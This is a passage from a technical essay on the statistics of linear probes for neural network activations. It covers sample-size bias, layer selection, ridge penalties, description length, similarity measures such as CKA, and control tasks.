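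The term pn/(n₁n₂) assumes that the examples are independent, which several sentences from one review may not be. Cross-validation has an advantage in such cases because it only requires the researcher to keep all the sentences from each review in the same set, A or B.

The method is popular in brain imaging. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several measures in simulations and four imaging datasets and found continuous distances substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. Accuracy is less reliable partly because it records only which side of the threshold an example falls on. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, a decoder for individual fingers was close to 100% correct, so the researchers used cross-validated distances instead.

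Uncorrected distances also distort comparisons between properties. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that the bias varies between pairs of conditions when their noise levels differ. With 100 activations and 400 examples, error in the means adds 1 to the squared distance if the classes are balanced, but 2.8 if only 40 examples are positive, so the property with fewer positive examples would look more strongly encoded. Researchers using brain-imaging software should also check whether it divides by the number of channels, as Diedrichsen and colleagues do, because this would make the 4,096-activation layer look eight times weaker than the 512-activation layer with the same Δ.

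### Unequal class sizes and a misplaced threshold

When one class has fewer training examples, LDA also puts the threshold in the wrong place. The usual midpoint rule compares each score with the score of the point halfway between the sample means. In coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, and with the covariance known, that midpoint score is

½(x̄₁ + x̄₀)ᵀ(x̄₁ − x̄₀) = ½(|x̄₁|² − |x̄₀|²),

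where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the sample means of the positive and negative examples. Noise lengthens both means, adding p/n₁ to one squared length and p/n₀ to the other. If positives are rare, p/n₁ is larger, so the threshold moves towards the positive class and the probe misses more positive examples. Estimating the covariance magnifies the shift.

Suppose only 40 of the 400 training examples are positive, again with p = 100 and Δ = 2. Wang and Jiang's formula for unequal classes then gives an accuracy of 62% on positive examples and 85% on negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. Their correction adds

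[(n−2)/(n−p−3)] · [p/(2n₁) − p/(2n₀)]

to every score, about 1.5 here. Both classes then have an accuracy of 75%. That is still below the 78% for 200 examples of each class, because 40 positive examples give a poor estimate of the positive mean.

This shift is separate from the deliberate one that maximises ordinary accuracy when positives are rare in the population. It can occur even if the test set is balanced. It does not affect AUROC, but errors in the probe's direction still lower AUROC. In the example, AUROC would be about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the oracle. Researchers can also choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled examples, which does not require the classes to be normally distributed.

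### The noise in the test score and the choice of layer

Even a fixed probe with a true accuracy of a will not score exactly a on m test examples. If the examples are independent, the standard error is

√(a(1−a)/m).

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 78% is 4.1 percentage points with 100 test examples and 1.3 with 1,000. Two probes tested on the same examples are best compared on the examples that only one of them classifies correctly. If probes with accuracies of 80% and 78% are tested on 1,000 examples, and only the first is right on 60 of them and only the second on 40, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.8.

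These formulas leave out the randomness in training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes with different random seeds to identify parts of speech from two layers of ELMo, an early language model. One seed gave 97.48% for the first layer and 97.31% for the second. Another gave 97.38% and 97.48%, reversing the order. With 56,684 test words, each accuracy had a standard error of less than 0.1 points, but this did not make the ranking reliable.

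Choosing the best of many layers on the test data inflates the score. If 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 200 examples, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best layer would appear to be almost 77% accurate. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be about half as large.

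The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that language models know but don't state, trained one probe per layer to recognise correct answers and picked the layer on a development set. It also removed training questions that shared facts with the test questions. *LUMOS* (2026) also selected the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set and took its probe scores from the test set. Its data are balanced by design, with one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

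### Learning curves

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples. It helps show whether accuracy is low because the property is weakly encoded or because the probe needs more data. In the width comparison, accuracy for the 512-activation layer is almost flat by 5,000 examples, but accuracy for the 4,096-activation layer rises 12 points between 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

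The shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. The gain from the last doubling is therefore a rough estimate of how much accuracy is still missing. In the 512-activation layer, accuracy rises by 1.2 points between 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and 1.2 points remain. In the wide layer, accuracy rises by 5.1 points between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, and 5.0 remain. The rule depends on the LDA formula, and test-set noise can hide a small gain, but it doesn't require a covariance matrix or an estimate of Δ.

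*Inside-Out* reports that its probe performed about as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, and concludes that 2,000 were enough. If so, more questions of the same kind should add little accuracy.

### Description length

Voita and Titov treat the number of examples a probe needs as part of what they want to measure. They propose scoring a representation by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first small block of labels at one bit each (for a yes/no property). Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, with −log₂q bits for a label to which the probe gave probability q. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue until the receiver has every label. In their experiments, the first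 block held 0.1% of the data, and the blocks grew until the last one held half of it.

The total number of bits is closely related to the area under a learning curve that plots log-loss. For example, suppose probes are trained on two layers with 10,000 balanced labels, and their log-loss drops from 1 bit per label to 0.5 bits after 1,250 examples for the first layer and 5,000 for the second. Encoding the labels takes 1,250 + 8,750 × 0.5 = 5,625 bits with the first layer and 5,000 + 5,000 × 0.5 = 7,500 bits with the second, although the final probes are equally good.

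Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. A weight takes more bits if the sender must specify it more precisely, so a simple probe needs few bits. They tested both codes on seven language tasks, comparing ELMo with a copy that had random weights above its word-embedding layer. The only task with two labels was coreference, which involves deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

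| Coreference | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 89.9% | 60 | 57.4 |
| Layer 1, trained | 92.9% | 51 | 50.3 |
| Layer 1, random | 90.7% | 65 | 54.5 |
| Layer 2, trained | 92.2% | 55 | 56.8 |
| Layer 2, random | 90.4% | 65 | 54.3 |

Training the model raises layer 1's accuracy by only 2.2 points, but the online code is 27% longer for the random layer than for the trained one. Voita and Titov conclude that the online and variational codes agree, and for the other six tasks both codes are shorter for the trained layers than for the random ones. For coreference, the codes disagree about layer 2, where the variational code is shorter for the random model. The probes in these experiments were small neural networks, so the numbers do not carry over directly to linear probes.

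The codelengths were more stable than accuracy across random seeds, and they separated the two ELMo layers whose ranking by accuracy had switched. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes. But description length shares some of accuracy's problems. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that uses one bit for every yes/no label. If a tenth of the labels are positive, a code that uses only the base rate and ignores the activations compresses them by a factor of 2.1.

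Description length does not correct for width either. A wide layer that needs more examples gets a longer code than a narrow one with the same Δ. This is intended, since the code measures how easily a probe can learn the property. The ranking of two layers by description length can also change as the dataset grows, because the early blocks, which take more bits per label, make up a smaller share of the total.

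Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to this dependence and propose fixing the loss in advance. One of their measures, ε sample complexity, is based on how many examples a probe needs to reach a loss of ε. If the loss is classification error, we can compare the two layers with Δ = 2 by the number of examples LDA needs to reach 80% accuracy, which is about 3,000 in the layer with 512 activations and 24,000 in the layer with 4,096. LDA cannot reach 85% in either layer with any number of examples, because the oracle accuracy of both is 84%.

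## What regularisation changes in the probe and in the quantity measured

The sample-size formula in the previous section is for LDA without a penalty, which does no better than guessing when there are as many activations as training examples. Most researchers therefore add a ridge penalty λ, which discourages large weights and can raise held-out accuracy considerably when there are few examples. But a penalised probe no longer measures ρ or Δ, because it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary little, even if those directions separate the classes well.

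### Ridge regression and penalised LDA share a direction

A ridge probe chooses w and b to minimise the average squared error plus a cost for the length of the weight vector,

average of (wᵀx + b − y)² + λ‖w‖².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives (Σ + λI)w = Cov(x, y), where I is the identity matrix, and hence

w = π(1−π)(Σ + λI)⁻¹d.

Penalised LDA adds λ to the variances in the within-class covariance instead, so its direction is (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹d. The two matrices still differ by π(1−π)ddᵀ, exactly as they did without the penalty, so the earlier argument works again. Putting A = Σ_w + λI into the Sherman–Morrison identity gives

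(Σ + λI)⁻¹d = (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹d / (1 + π(1−π)Δ_λ²), with Δ_λ² = dᵀ(Σ_w + λI)⁻¹d.

The directions are therefore the same for every λ. But researchers comparing software should check how each program defines the penalty. Many programs add it to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their average, so with 48 training examples, a penalty setting of 1 corresponds to λ = 1/48.

The penalty also restores the equivalence when there are more activations than examples. Without it, the pseudo-inverses of the total and within-class covariance gave perpendicular directions in the example with two positive sentences, (2, 1) and (4, 1), and one negative sentence, (0, 0). With a penalty, both methods give weights proportional to

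(3/(0.67 + λ), 1/λ).

At λ = 0.01, the probe's weight vector lies almost entirely along the second activation, which is the maximal data piling direction. At λ = 1 the weights are (1.8, 1), and for very large λ their direction approaches that of the mean difference, (3, 1). When the covariance is invertible, the direction starts at the ordinary LDA solution and also approaches the mean difference as λ grows.

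Principal components show what happens along the way. These are perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated over the whole dataset. If sⱼ² is the variance along axis j and cⱼ the covariance of that coordinate with the label, the ridge weight is

wⱼ = cⱼ / (sⱼ² + λ).

The penalty multiplies each least-squares weight by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ). This factor is close to 1 where the variance sⱼ² is much larger than λ, one half where the two are equal, and close to 0 where the variance is much smaller.

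### A property in a low-variance direction

Suppose a layer has two directions that are uncorrelated within each class. The first has a within-class variance of 1 and a mean difference of 1. The second has a within-class variance of 0.01 and a mean difference of 0.2. The first direction contributes 1 to Δ² and the second contributes 0.2²/0.01 = 4, so Δ² = 5. For normal, balanced classes, the oracle accuracy is 87% with both directions, 84% with the second alone and 69% with the first alone.

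The researcher in the following table knows the true means and covariance, so the penalty has no estimation error to reduce.

| λ | Weight on the second direction relative to the first | Accuracy | Correlation of the score with the label | Penalised criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 75% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 71% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
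| Mean difference | 0.20 | 70% | 0.46 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the probe is barely better than one that ignores the second direction. An unpenalised probe with enough data would reach 87%, so a researcher who saw only the 71% might wrongly conclude that the layer encodes the property weakly.

The last column is the quantity that the penalised probe maximises,

Cov(wᵀx, y) / √((wᵀΣw + λ‖w‖²) · Var(y)).

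The largest value of the penalised canonical correlation objective, ρ_λ, satisfies ρ_λ² = π(1−π)dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d. At λ = 0 this is the squared canonical correlation. For λ > 0, ρ_λ is no longer a correlation, because the penalty makes its denominator larger than the product of the standard deviations. As λ grows, ρ_λ therefore falls towards zero, while the correlation between the score and the label levels off at 0.46. Researchers using penalised canonical correlation analysis should compute the score's correlation with the label on held-out data instead of reporting ρ_λ as ρ.

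The penalty also means that the probe's accuracy is no longer invariant to invertible linear maps of the activations. If another layer had the same activations multiplied by ten, all its variances would be a hundred times larger, and λ = 1 would have the effect that 0.01 has here. The probe's accuracy would be 86% in one layer and 71% in the other, although both encode the property equally strongly. Using the same λ for all layers can therefore create differences in accuracy that come only from the size of the activations.

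Dividing each activation by its standard deviation can remove this problem, but the result depends on how the neurons align with the two directions in the example. If each direction is a separate neuron, standardising brings the accuracy at λ = 1 back to 87%. If each neuron instead carries an equal mixture of the two directions, both neurons have similar variances, so standardising changes little and the accuracy stays at 71%.

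### What the penalty saves

With real data, the penalty also limits the errors that come from dividing by small, poorly estimated variances. Whether this benefit outweighs the loss in the previous example depends on how the variances are distributed and on the number of training examples.

Dobriban and Wager calculate the net effect for normal, balanced classes with a shared covariance, when p and n are both large and γ = p/n is fixed. They assume that the mean difference is random, with components of the same typical size in every direction, so that the property favours neither high-variance nor low-variance directions. The error rate of penalised LDA then approaches Φ(−Θ), where

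Θ = α²τ / √(α²η + ξ)

and α² is a quarter of the squared length of d. The other three quantities depend on λ, γ and the eigenvalues of the estimated within-class covariance. Let m be the average of 1/(eigenvalue + λ) and m′ the average of 1/(eigenvalue + λ)², and define

v = γm + (1−γ)/λ and v′ = γm′ + (1−γ)/λ².

Then τ = λmv, η = (v − λv′)/γ and ξ = v′/v² − 1. The η term comes from the variance the scores would have if the mean difference were known, and ξ comes from the noise in estimating that difference.

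The result also has a geometric reading. If ŵ is the trained probe's weight vector, define the angle θ between it and the best direction by

cos θ = ŵᵀd / (Δ√(ŵᵀΣ_wŵ)).

If θ is the angle between the trained probe's direction and the best direction, measured in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, the probe's accuracy is Φ(cos θ · Δ/2). This is the oracle formula with Δ multiplied by cos θ. Equivalently, cos θ is the within-class correlation between the trained probe's scores and those of the best possible probe. In the two-direction example, the probe with λ = 1 is 61° from the best direction. The penalty alone produces that angle, and in practice estimation error adds to it.

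As λ approaches zero, Dobriban and Wager's formula reduces to the one for unpenalised LDA. For very large λ it gives

Θ = α² / √(α²E[T] + γE[T²]),

where T stands for the true within-class variance along a randomly chosen principal axis. This formula works for any γ, including values above 1, because the mean difference needs no inverse.

The following table applies these results to a layer with as many activations as training examples (γ = 1) and Δ = 2, so the oracle accuracy is 84%. It covers a case where the within-class variance is 1 in every direction and a case where it is 1 in half the directions and 0.01 in the rest.

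| λ | All variances equal | Half of them a hundred times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 53% |
| 1 | 74% | 51% |
| Mean difference | 76% | 51% |

When the variances are equal, the covariance matrix has no useful information for the probe, so ignoring it works best. When they are unequal, the low-variance half contributes 99% of Δ², and a large penalty makes the probe almost useless. A small penalty works better than no penalty or a large one, but the probe still performs far worse than the oracle.

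The two columns have the same Δ and γ. Those two numbers determine the limiting accuracy of unpenalised LDA, but a penalised probe's accuracy depends on the whole set of variances. Dobriban and Wager show this with two simulated covariance structures that have a similar ratio of largest to smallest variance and an oracle error of 1%. Penalised LDA made far more errors on one than on the other. In another simulation, with 500 activations and 500 examples, unpenalised LDA did poorly, but a mild penalty worked well when neighbouring activations were strongly correlated.

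They also find that as the layer encodes the property more strongly, the angle does not shrink to zero and the best λ approaches a value determined by γ and the variances. For ridge regression, the best penalty is instead γ divided by the signal strength, which goes to zero as the signal grows. Both methods give the same direction for a binary label, but the results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the data. In their regression model, the true weights are random and equally large in all directions, while in their classification model this is true of the mean difference. A ridge penalty suits the first assumption exactly but is only a rule of thumb under the second. Researchers training a probe can't know in advance which assumption is closer to the truth, so it makes sense to choose λ on validation data.

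### Shrinkage and principal components

Statisticians often describe the same penalty as shrinkage. Jerome Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis, from 1989, includes a step that mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

(1−s)Σ̂_w + s·t·I,

where t is the average variance and s is between 0 and 1. Taking out the factor 1−s shows that this gives the same direction as a ridge penalty of λ = st/(1−s). The advantage of s is that it has no units, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change its effect. (Friedman's method has a second setting, which moves each class's own covariance towards the pooled one, for classes with different covariances.)

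Even a small s can impose a large penalty. In the two-direction example the average variance is 0.505, so s = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.056, which lowers the accuracy of the probe with known means and covariance from 87% to 78%. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a popular formula for estimating s from the data without a validation set. They designed it to keep the squared error of the whole covariance matrix small. Because that error depends mainly on the large variances, the formula may give an s that is too large for a property in a low-variance direction.

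One can also fit an unpenalised probe to only the k principal components with the largest variance. This removes the low-variance components completely, whereas ridge reduces their weights gradually. In the two-direction example with balanced classes, the first principal component has 98.6% of the total variance, but a probe restricted to it is only 69% accurate. SVCCA, described earlier, reduces each layer in this way before canonical correlation analysis. Its recommended threshold of 99% of the variance would keep both components here, but a threshold of 95% would remove the more informative one.

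Discarding components can still raise accuracy when data are scarce. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 activations, 5,000 training examples and Δ = 2, unpenalised LDA was 62% accurate. If the researcher keeps 500 components and these contain all of the separation, γ falls from 0.82 to 0.1 and accuracy rises to about 82%. Even if the discarded components contained four-fifths of Δ², the smaller probe would be slightly more accurate than the full one. (These figures treat the components as fixed in advance, although in practice the researcher estimates them too.) An increase in held-out accuracy after compression is therefore not evidence that the discarded components carried no information about the property.

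### Why logistic regression needs a penalty

In logistic regression, the penalty also keeps the weights finite when the training classes are linearly separable. If one activation is 1 for every positive sentence and −1 for every negative one, a weight of 1 gives an average loss of 0.31 and a weight of 5 gives 0.007. The loss keeps falling as the weight grows but never reaches zero. Adding (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.01 puts the minimum at a weight of about 3.4.

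Training data in probing are often linearly separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a linear classifier could separate the training data in 28 layers on each of six datasets. The classifier did so in 152 of the 168 cases (90.5%). Some fits triggered convergence warnings, so the paper treats the count as an indication rather than proof.

The direction of the penalised logistic probe also changes with λ. When λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along the mean difference d, so the direction approaches d, as it does for ridge regression. When λ is very small and the data are separable, the direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whereas ridge regression with more activations than examples approaches the data piling direction. The two probes can therefore differ substantially under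 a weak penalty, but they become nearly interchangeable under a strong one.

### Tuning the penalty across six models

RAPTOR is a logistic probe whose penalty strength, λ, is chosen separately for each model, layer and property. Gao and colleagues wanted directions that they could add to a model's activations to alter its output, so they needed probes to be stable as well as accurate. They take the activations at the last token, standardise them with the training set's mean and standard deviation, and try 100 values of λ. They keep the value with the highest accuracy on a validation set and refit the probe on the training and validation data together. They then test the probe on a separate fifth of the examples.

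They compared this with a logistic probe whose penalty was always one divided by the number of training examples, and with a mean-difference probe whose threshold is halfway between the class means. The experiment covered six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six datasets, including film-review sentiment, hate speech and sarcastic headlines.

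| Probe | Accuracy averaged over layers | Accuracy at the layer chosen on validation data | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning added 3.5 percentage points to the layer average compared with the fixed penalty, and 7.2 points compared with the mean difference. At the best layer, the gains were 3.1 and 4.0 points. The gain from tuning varied widely between properties. In the largest Llama model, the tuned probe averaged 77.4% for hate speech and the fixed one 71.0%, but for statements about cities the two scored 96.5% and 96.1%. A study using the fixed penalty would therefore have exaggerated how much more strongly this model encodes the cities property than hate speech.

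The tuned linear probe also did about as well as xRFM, a more complicated nonlinear method. xRFM had almost the same average accuracy over layers, 81.9%, and slightly lower accuracy at the best layer. On one dataset of factual statements, the tuned probe beat xRFM by 1.9 points at the best layer, but this advantage disappeared when all statements about the same subject were kept on the same side of the split.

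The comparison with the mean difference does not isolate the effect of λ, because the mean-difference probe used raw activations and the logistic probes used standardised ones. With a very large λ, the tuned probe's weight on a raw activation would approach the mean difference divided by that activation's variance, not the mean difference itself. Some of the 7.2 points may therefore come from standardisation, and testing a mean-difference probe on standardised activations would show how many.

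To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time randomly dropping a fifth of the training and validation examples, and averaged the absolute cosine between every pair of resulting directions. They did this for three of the models and all six datasets, 768 layers in total. The tuned probe was more stable than the fixed one in 15 of the 18 model-dataset combinations. Any two runs shared about 80% of their examples, so these cosines are higher than independent samples would give.

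The mean difference was the most stable and the least accurate of the three. This fits the two-direction example, where the mean difference with unlimited data is perfectly reproducible but still 62° from the best direction. A stable direction varies little between samples, but it may not be the best one or one that the model uses.

### What RAPTOR's theory covers

Gao and colleagues explain the effect of λ with a model in which the activations are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The label is random, and its log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations, whose strength they call κ. As in Dobriban and Wager's analysis, p and n grow together, but Gao and colleagues use the ratio n/p, which they call δ, instead of p/n.

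They split the trained weight vector into a part along the true direction, of size a, and a part perpendicular to it, of size q. Three equations determine a, q and an auxiliary quantity from λ, κ and n/p. Accuracy then depends only on κ and the ratio a/q. It is 50% when a/q is zero and approaches the oracle accuracy as the ratio grows. The cosine between the trained and the true direction is a/√(a² + q²). For two probes trained on independent samples, the perpendicular parts are unrelated, so the cosine between the probes is about

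a² / (a² + q²),

the square of the cosine that each has with the truth. Two such probes with a cosine of 0.81 would each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. This conversion doesn't apply to the stability scores above, because those runs shared most of their data.

The theory explains why reducing noise in the weights improves both accuracy and stability. It can't show how the penalty disadvantages low-variance directions, because it assumes all directions have the same variance. Dobriban and Wager's analysis allows unequal variances and so covers both effects, but it applies to LDA, not logistic regression.

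The theory predicts that accuracy follows the ratio n/p. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data in each of 12 settings (two models, three datasets and two layers). For each fraction, they predicted the accuracy by putting statistics of the probe's scores into the theoretical formula. Across settings, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, and the median ordinary correlation was 0.90.

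These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The width p was constant within each setting, so the sample size n and the ratio n/p rose in exact proportion, and the test cannot separate their effects. Each correlation is based on only six sample sizes, and Gao and colleagues report the best correlation over a range of penalties. Almost any theory in which more examples help would predict the observed order. A stricter test would also vary p, for example by comparing models of different widths, and check whether accuracies match when n/p is the same.

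### From canonical correlation to linear CKA

Researchers who compare whole networks face the same choice about low-variance directions. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. They prove that such a measure gives the same value for all representations with at least as many neurons as examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. For a yes/no label, this means that the sample canonical correlation is always 1 when p is large enough. They also argue that the variance of a direction is meaningful, because gradient descent learns first along high-variance directions and networks trained from different random initialisations develop similar large principal components.

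Their alternative is linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA. For two sets of activations, it adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one set and every neuron in the other, and then normalises by the size of each set's own covariance matrix. If the second set is a single binary label, the sum is ‖π(1−π)d‖² and the label's own variance is π(1−π), which leaves

CKA = π(1−π)‖d‖² / ‖Σ‖_F.

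The Frobenius norm ‖Σ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ. The formula for linear CKA contains no inverse, so directions count in proportion to their absolute size. In the two-direction example with balanced classes, linear CKA is 0.208. Removing the second direction would lower it only to 0.200, but would lower the oracle accuracy from 87% to 69%.

Penalised canonical correlation connects the two measures. In the canonical ridge method, which H. D. Vinod proposed in 1976, each set of variables has its own ridge penalty. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the resulting values are no longer correlations and shrink towards zero as the penalties grow, so they divide by a term that shrinks at the same rate. For one binary label, their normalised index becomes

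ρ_λ² / √(Σⱼ (sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ))²),

where the sum runs over the principal components. As λ goes to infinity, this becomes linear CKA. At λ = 0, every term in the sum equals 1 and the index is ρ²/√p, not ρ². In the two-direction example it falls from 0.39 at λ = 0 to 0.21. The factor √p also means that a layer with 4,096 activations would score only about a third as high at λ = 0 as a layer with 512 and the same ρ. Kornblith and colleagues give other normalisations that start at ρ², but for a single label those do not end at linear CKA.

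The experiments in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" support linear CKA for its intended purpose. One experiment trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting points and tested whether each measure could match a layer in one copy with the same layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the mean squared canonical correlation and 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. In Transformer encoders for translation, however, all the measures did much better than chance, and canonical correlation beat linear CKA at several places in the network.

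None of these tests measured whether a layer contains a particular property. Two networks may well share their large principal components while differing in a low-variance direction that determines a probe's accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues make the related point that the penalties in canonical ridge can improve predictions on new data but make it less clear what "similarity" means. Similarly, the most accurate penalised probe need not give the most faithful value of Δ.

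### Similarity as an average over probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that these similarity measures are themselves averages over probes. Suppose two networks process the same M inputs, and let z be a list of M target values, such as sentiment labels. For each network, find the weights that maximise the agreement between the readout and z, minus a penalty

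½wᵀ(aΣ + bI)w.

The term with a limits how much the readout varies, and the term with b limits the size of the weights. Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives ridge regression. The two networks are similar with respect to z if their readouts are similar. Harvey and colleagues measure this similarity by the inner product of the two lists of M outputs.

They then average this inner product over random targets whose values have unit variance and are uncorrelated across inputs. After normalisation, setting a = 0 gives linear CKA, and setting b = 0 gives the mean squared canonical correlation for two networks of equal width. The two measures average over the same tasks and differ only in the penalty on the readout. For a centred binary target, the readout is the mean-difference probe for linear CKA and the LDA direction for canonical correlation.

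The random targets are not meaningful properties, however. Nearly all of them resemble labels that someone assigned to the sentences by chance. For a single network, ρ_λ² measures how well the penalised readout agrees with one particular target. Averaged over random targets, it is about

(1/M) Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ).

The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of v/(v + λ) over all components, where v is a component's variance and λ is the penalty. At λ = 0 the sum equals p, the number of components. Dividing it by M, the number of training examples, gives p/M, which is essentially the average squared correlation that random labels produced on training data. If 100 components have a variance of 1 and another 3,996 have a variance of 0.01, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the sum from 4,096 to about 454. The penalty limits the fitting of noise by removing about nine-tenths of the contribution from each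 low-variance component.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all possible targets. The worst can be much lower than the average, so a high similarity between two layers doesn't guarantee that probes for sentiment would agree. To study one property, a researcher can use its labels as z instead of averaging over targets. Harvey and colleagues cover only regression and leave classifiers to future work, but the difference is small with two classes because least squares and LDA share a direction under any ridge penalty.

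## Separating what the model encodes from other sources of accuracy

A sentiment probe may be accurate because of something other than sentiment, such as review length if positive reviews tend to be longer. More training examples, a better-chosen penalty or a cleaner test set can't fix this, because length and sentiment are correlated in the population as well as in the sample.

### Random labels that carry over to new sentences

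*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines this problem for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and most words in a test set also occur in the training set. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences by identifying each word and predicting its usual tag.

Their control task measures how much accuracy a probe can gain from this strategy. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and used it for every occurrence of that word. These tags have no connection with grammar, but a probe can predict them in new sentences if the activations show which word is present. Shuffling labels one example at a time would instead reduce held-out accuracy to chance. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus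 accuracy on the control task. They found the following for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random word tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe was far better at memorising words. Dropout, then the most common way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

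Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that this may explain that layer's small lead in accuracy.

That explanation implies that accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore objects that a representation may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

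For a yes/no property, the researcher can assign random labels to groups that might offer a shortcut. In the sentiment example, the researcher could give each restaurant a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same restaurants. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for positions in a chain of reasoning, because the hidden states they took from earlier positions led to correct answers more often. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke every other link. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, so the probes detected more than a state's position.

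### Should a probe be allowed to memorise?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction behind selectivity, seeing "no difference" between learning the task and finding the structure in the representation. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between the representation and the property. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on that quantity, so they recommend that researchers use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

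The argument's proponents acknowledge that it has an awkward consequence. If a language model such as BERT gives every sentence a different set of activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language that doesn't depend on BERT.

This is a strong argument against using mutual information as the measure of encoding, but it doesn't undermine the linear claim, which is about the form the information takes. Nor does a linear probe that generalises need a defence against the charge of having "learned the task", since the linear rule it found does exist in the representation. It remains unclear whether the rule relies on word identity or on context, and for this Pimentel and colleagues propose a useful comparison. They choose a control function c(x) that keeps only the information they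 regard as trivial, such as which word is present. The gain is then

I(y; x) − I(y; c(x)) = I(y; x | c(x)),

the information that the representation adds to the control. They estimated it with deep probes in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain in only five languages, and it was always below 9% of the label's total uncertainty. For the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in every language and reached 12% in English.

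Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the BERT probes must have been further from the best possible probe than the fastText probes were. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a reason to study how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave that work to others.

### The same probe on an untrained network

Another common control is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer.

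Random layers can do this well because they can preserve the information in their input. Even a random invertible linear map leaves the separation Δ unchanged, and word identity alone is a good predictor of part of speech. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the two probes reached similar accuracies in different ways. On a task that depends more on context, predicting which other word each word attaches to, the untrained network scored 79.9% and the two trained layers scored 89.7% and 84.5%.

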